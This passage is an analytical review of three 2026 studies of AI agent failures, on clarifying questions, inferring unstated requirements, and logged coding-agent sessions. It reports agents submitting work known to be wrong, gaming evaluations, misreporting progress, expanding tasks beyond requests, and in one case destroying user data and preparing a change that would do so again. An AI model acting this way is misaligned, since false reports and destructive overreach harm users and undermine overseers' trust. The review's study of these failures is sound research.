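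With all the information supplied, the four main models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts. With the gaps and the colleague, they solved 5–39%. Trinh and colleagues then classified more than 3,600 failure traces as problems of tool use, logic or "alignment", and divided each group further. For the database tasks, the published percentages correspond to these numbers of alignment failures, with and without the colleague:

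| What the agent did | Failure traces |
|---|---:|
| Redefined the goal from the start | 118 |
| Submitted work despite explicit evidence that it was wrong | 58 |
| Invented something to fill a gap | 10 |
| Deliberately cut the task short or gamed the evaluation | 6 |

Trinh and colleagues' example of the largest category looks more like a misunderstanding of the request than the goal mismatch that the category seems to describe. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind, without recognizing that it had changed the task.

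The second category comes closest to a knowing-doing gap. Trinh and colleagues single out Claude Opus 4.6. When it had no colleague to ask, 45% of its alignment failures were in this category, and the next highest figure was 20%. But the 45% is nine of 20 traces, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 66%. When the colleague was available, Claude's figure was 40% and GPT-5.3-Codex's was 35%, so the two models no longer differed much.

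The nine traces also come from runs in which the agent had no good option. The researchers had selected tasks that agents almost never solved without the missing information, and the agent had nobody to ask. Typically, Claude reasoned that the task was impossible and submitted an empty result, which may have been the most honest thing it could submit. The eight traces from runs with a colleague are better evidence because Claude could have asked another question.

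The category may also partly reflect how openly a model reasons. The researchers saw only Claude state that a task was infeasible. A model that reached the same conclusion without writing it down would be harder to place in this category.

Claude Sonnet 4 assigned the labels using written rubrics. When it labelled the same material again, the new labels agreed with the originals at κ = 0.928, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This score does not measure agreement with people, since a judge that always mistook an honest empty result for a careless one could still score 1. The researchers also checked random samples by hand and revised the rubrics until they found no systematic disagreement.

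Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to ask better questions. It received 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and earned a further reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Some of the improvement carried over between database work and software engineering, in both directions. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve. But as in the bandit experiments, the training may have changed what the model preferred as well as what it could do.

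### Violations that appeared on screen

The colleague in those tasks always knew what was missing. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies requests from users who do not know everything their task requires. In its main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly as the owner asks will charge those customers twice.

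Each of the 64 tasks had five requirements, which an agent could discover from the files, the records or its own experiments. The opening request covered at most two of them. If a submission failed, a simulated user described a consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent could try again, up to four submissions in all. On the first submission, the eight strongest models' success rates were 53–67 percentage points lower than when every requirement was written out.

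Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed episodes from twelve models and gave each one a primary cause:

| Primary cause of failure | Episodes |
|---|---:|
| Replaced a documented rule with one of its own | 25 |
| Ran a check that displayed the violation, but never made the needed edit | 21 |
| Repaired the reported case and not the rule behind it | 11 |
| Followed the user's mistaken belief against the records | 10 |
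| Never ran the decisive test | 5 |
| Broke a requirement that it had already met | 4 |
| Collapsed, for example by repeating the same call | 24 |

The discussion of the audit gives no rate of agreement between labellers, and some of the categories could easily overlap. An episode in which an agent defended its own rule while its checks showed the violation would fit both of the first two rows, but it could count in only one. The mix of models also affects the percentages. Eighteen of the episodes came from small Qwen and Gemma models, and 14 of those were collapses. Without these models, the second row would make up 21–26% of the failures, depending on how many of its episodes came from them.

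The agents in the 21 episodes did nothing about the violations on the screen, but they may not have recognized them. An agent may have overlooked the line, or read it without seeing that anything was wrong, since nobody had told it about the requirement. An agent adding a payment retry could even take a second charge as proof that the retry works. Researchers could find out by stopping the agent after the check and asking what the output shows and whether the user would accept it. If the agent answered correctly and still made no edit, there would be a knowing-doing gap to explain.

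Other results from the study favour missing knowledge as the main cause. Of the requirements that the simulated user's messages had pointed to, 40% remained unmet after two more submissions. In 84% of those cases, the same model met the requirement when it was written out in the original request. The models could evidently do the work, but they seem to have missed the rule behind the incident. Liu and colleagues attribute most failures to "evidence use" and not to "execution". By execution they mean carrying out the work, so this finding does not rule out that an agent drew the right conclusion and failed to act on it.

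The wording of the system prompt also affected the results. The eight strongest models met 16–34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first submission when the prompt told them to treat the request as evidence of what the user needed than when it told them to treat the request as complete. Some of the failures therefore depended on how the agent understood its job, although a large gap remained even with the better prompt.

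### Coding agents in daily use

Researchers wrote the requirements for both of those benchmarks, but in real use the best available sign of what someone wanted is often their complaint. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 logged sessions between developers and coding agents. They distinguish instruction misalignment, in which the agent does not correctly do what the developer explicitly asked, from intention misalignment, in which it does not work out what the developer meant. They counted an episode of misalignment only if the developer corrected the agent or objected, and one episode could involve both kinds.

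This distinction does not separate wrong goals from failures of execution. One developer asked for pagination, but the agent built a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled, and the developer had to ask how to reach the next page. The agent misjudged what the developer wanted, probably because the request was vague. It is harder to tell why an agent broke an instruction, because the agent may have forgotten it, failed to carry it out, or prioritized something else.

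Tang and colleagues also labelled the cause of each episode. The last column below is an interpretation of their categories, not part of the study.

| Cause | Share of episodes | Possible diagnosis |
|---|---:|---|
| Did not follow an instruction it had clearly received | 36.5% | Execution failure or goal mismatch |
| Impossible to determine from the log | 26.9% | Any of the three |
| Unclear or incomplete request | 15.4% | Missing knowledge |
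| Acted before gathering enough information | 11.1% | Missing knowledge |
| Expanded the task beyond the request | 9.5% | Missing knowledge or goal mismatch |
| Lost track of earlier context | 4.3% | Missing knowledge |
| Let a default habit override an explicit constraint | 2.4% | Execution failure or goal mismatch |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some episodes have two causes. The first category, which is the most common, covers cases where the agent had a clear instruction and no more specific explanation applied. It therefore mostly describes what happened rather than why, and a wrong goal is hardest to tell apart from a failure of execution in these cases.

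In one of the most serious episodes, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords, and the agent changed the configuration in a way that destroyed existing user data. After the developer complained furiously, the agent prepared another change that would have deleted the data again. It then wrote that it needed to stop touching that configuration entirely. The agent may not have known what the first change would do. The second attempt is harder to excuse because the agent knew about the loss by then, though it may not have realized that the new change would have the same effect.

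Agents misreported the state of their work in 22.6% of episodes. In one, an agent confirmed that all ten parts of a task were complete, and the developer replied that the feature had crashed because the database lacked a column. The agent may have believed its report or known that it had not tested the feature. Almost half of these misreports are labeled as having a cause that cannot be determined from the log.

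The sessions also include consistent errors that can be explained without a goal. Tang and colleagues compared successive sessions in the same project and found that malformed commands and similar operational errors had the strongest tendency to recur. Among pairs where both sessions had some misalignment, the second was about four times as likely as usual to contain such an error if the first did. In one case, an agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of the command line did not accept. An agent that keeps making this mistake is probably working in the same unfamiliar environment each time.

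### How the counting rules change the result

Counting only visible objections keeps researchers from substituting their own standards for the developer's. But it leaves out mistakes that developers fix without comment or never notice. Developers wouldn't object to a shortcut that an agent had successfully hidden, so these data cannot show how often agents conceal what they have done.

The rule may also distort comparisons. Developers who worked with an agent inside a code editor had 0.132 episodes of misalignment per message, compared with 0.051 for those who used the command line. Command-line agents may have behaved better, but developers also tend to give them longer jobs and may see less of what they do, which would leave fewer occasions to object.

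GPT-5.4 read whole conversations to find the episodes and flagged 29,896 in its first pass. In a second pass, it rejected almost half of these, leaving 16,118. In 42% of the rejected cases, the main problem was that GPT-5.4 had applied its own idea of good conduct even though the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. In the rest, the claim depended on something missing from the log, such as whether the agent had edited a file outside the chat. Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

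Small changes to the second pass can greatly change how many episodes are counted. When the researchers removed the list of reasons for rejecting an episode and kept only the general criterion, the share of episodes that survived rose from 56% to 74% in their test. They inspected 30 of the additional episodes by hand, and 27 were false. A rise of that size across all the candidates would add about 5,300 episodes, increasing the total by roughly a third.

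The cause labels are less reliable than the episodes themselves. Two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes and chose the same causes 65% of the time. GPT-5.4, which labelled the whole collection, matched the answers the researchers later agreed on 72% of the time.

How researchers treat doubtful cases matters even more. Tang and colleagues keep a separate category for episodes whose cause they cannot determine, so that failures to follow a clear instruction make up 36% of the total. If they had left the undetermined episodes out, the figure would be about 50%, and if they had assumed that every undetermined episode was a failure of this kind, it would be about 63%. (Both calculations assume that no undetermined episode has a second label.)

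Tang and colleagues found that misalignment per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints and false progress reports made up a growing share of what remained. A growing share does not necessarily mean more cases. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages while the share of broken constraints rose from 30% to 40%, broken constraints would still fall from 3 to 2.4 per 100 messages.

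These figures don't directly show how many episodes involved wrong goals, because that depends on how a researcher interprets the logs. A researcher who assumed ordinary error whenever the log was ambiguous would find very few wrong goals in this collection, but one who took every violation of a clearly received instruction as a sign of a wrong goal would find them in more than a third of the episodes.
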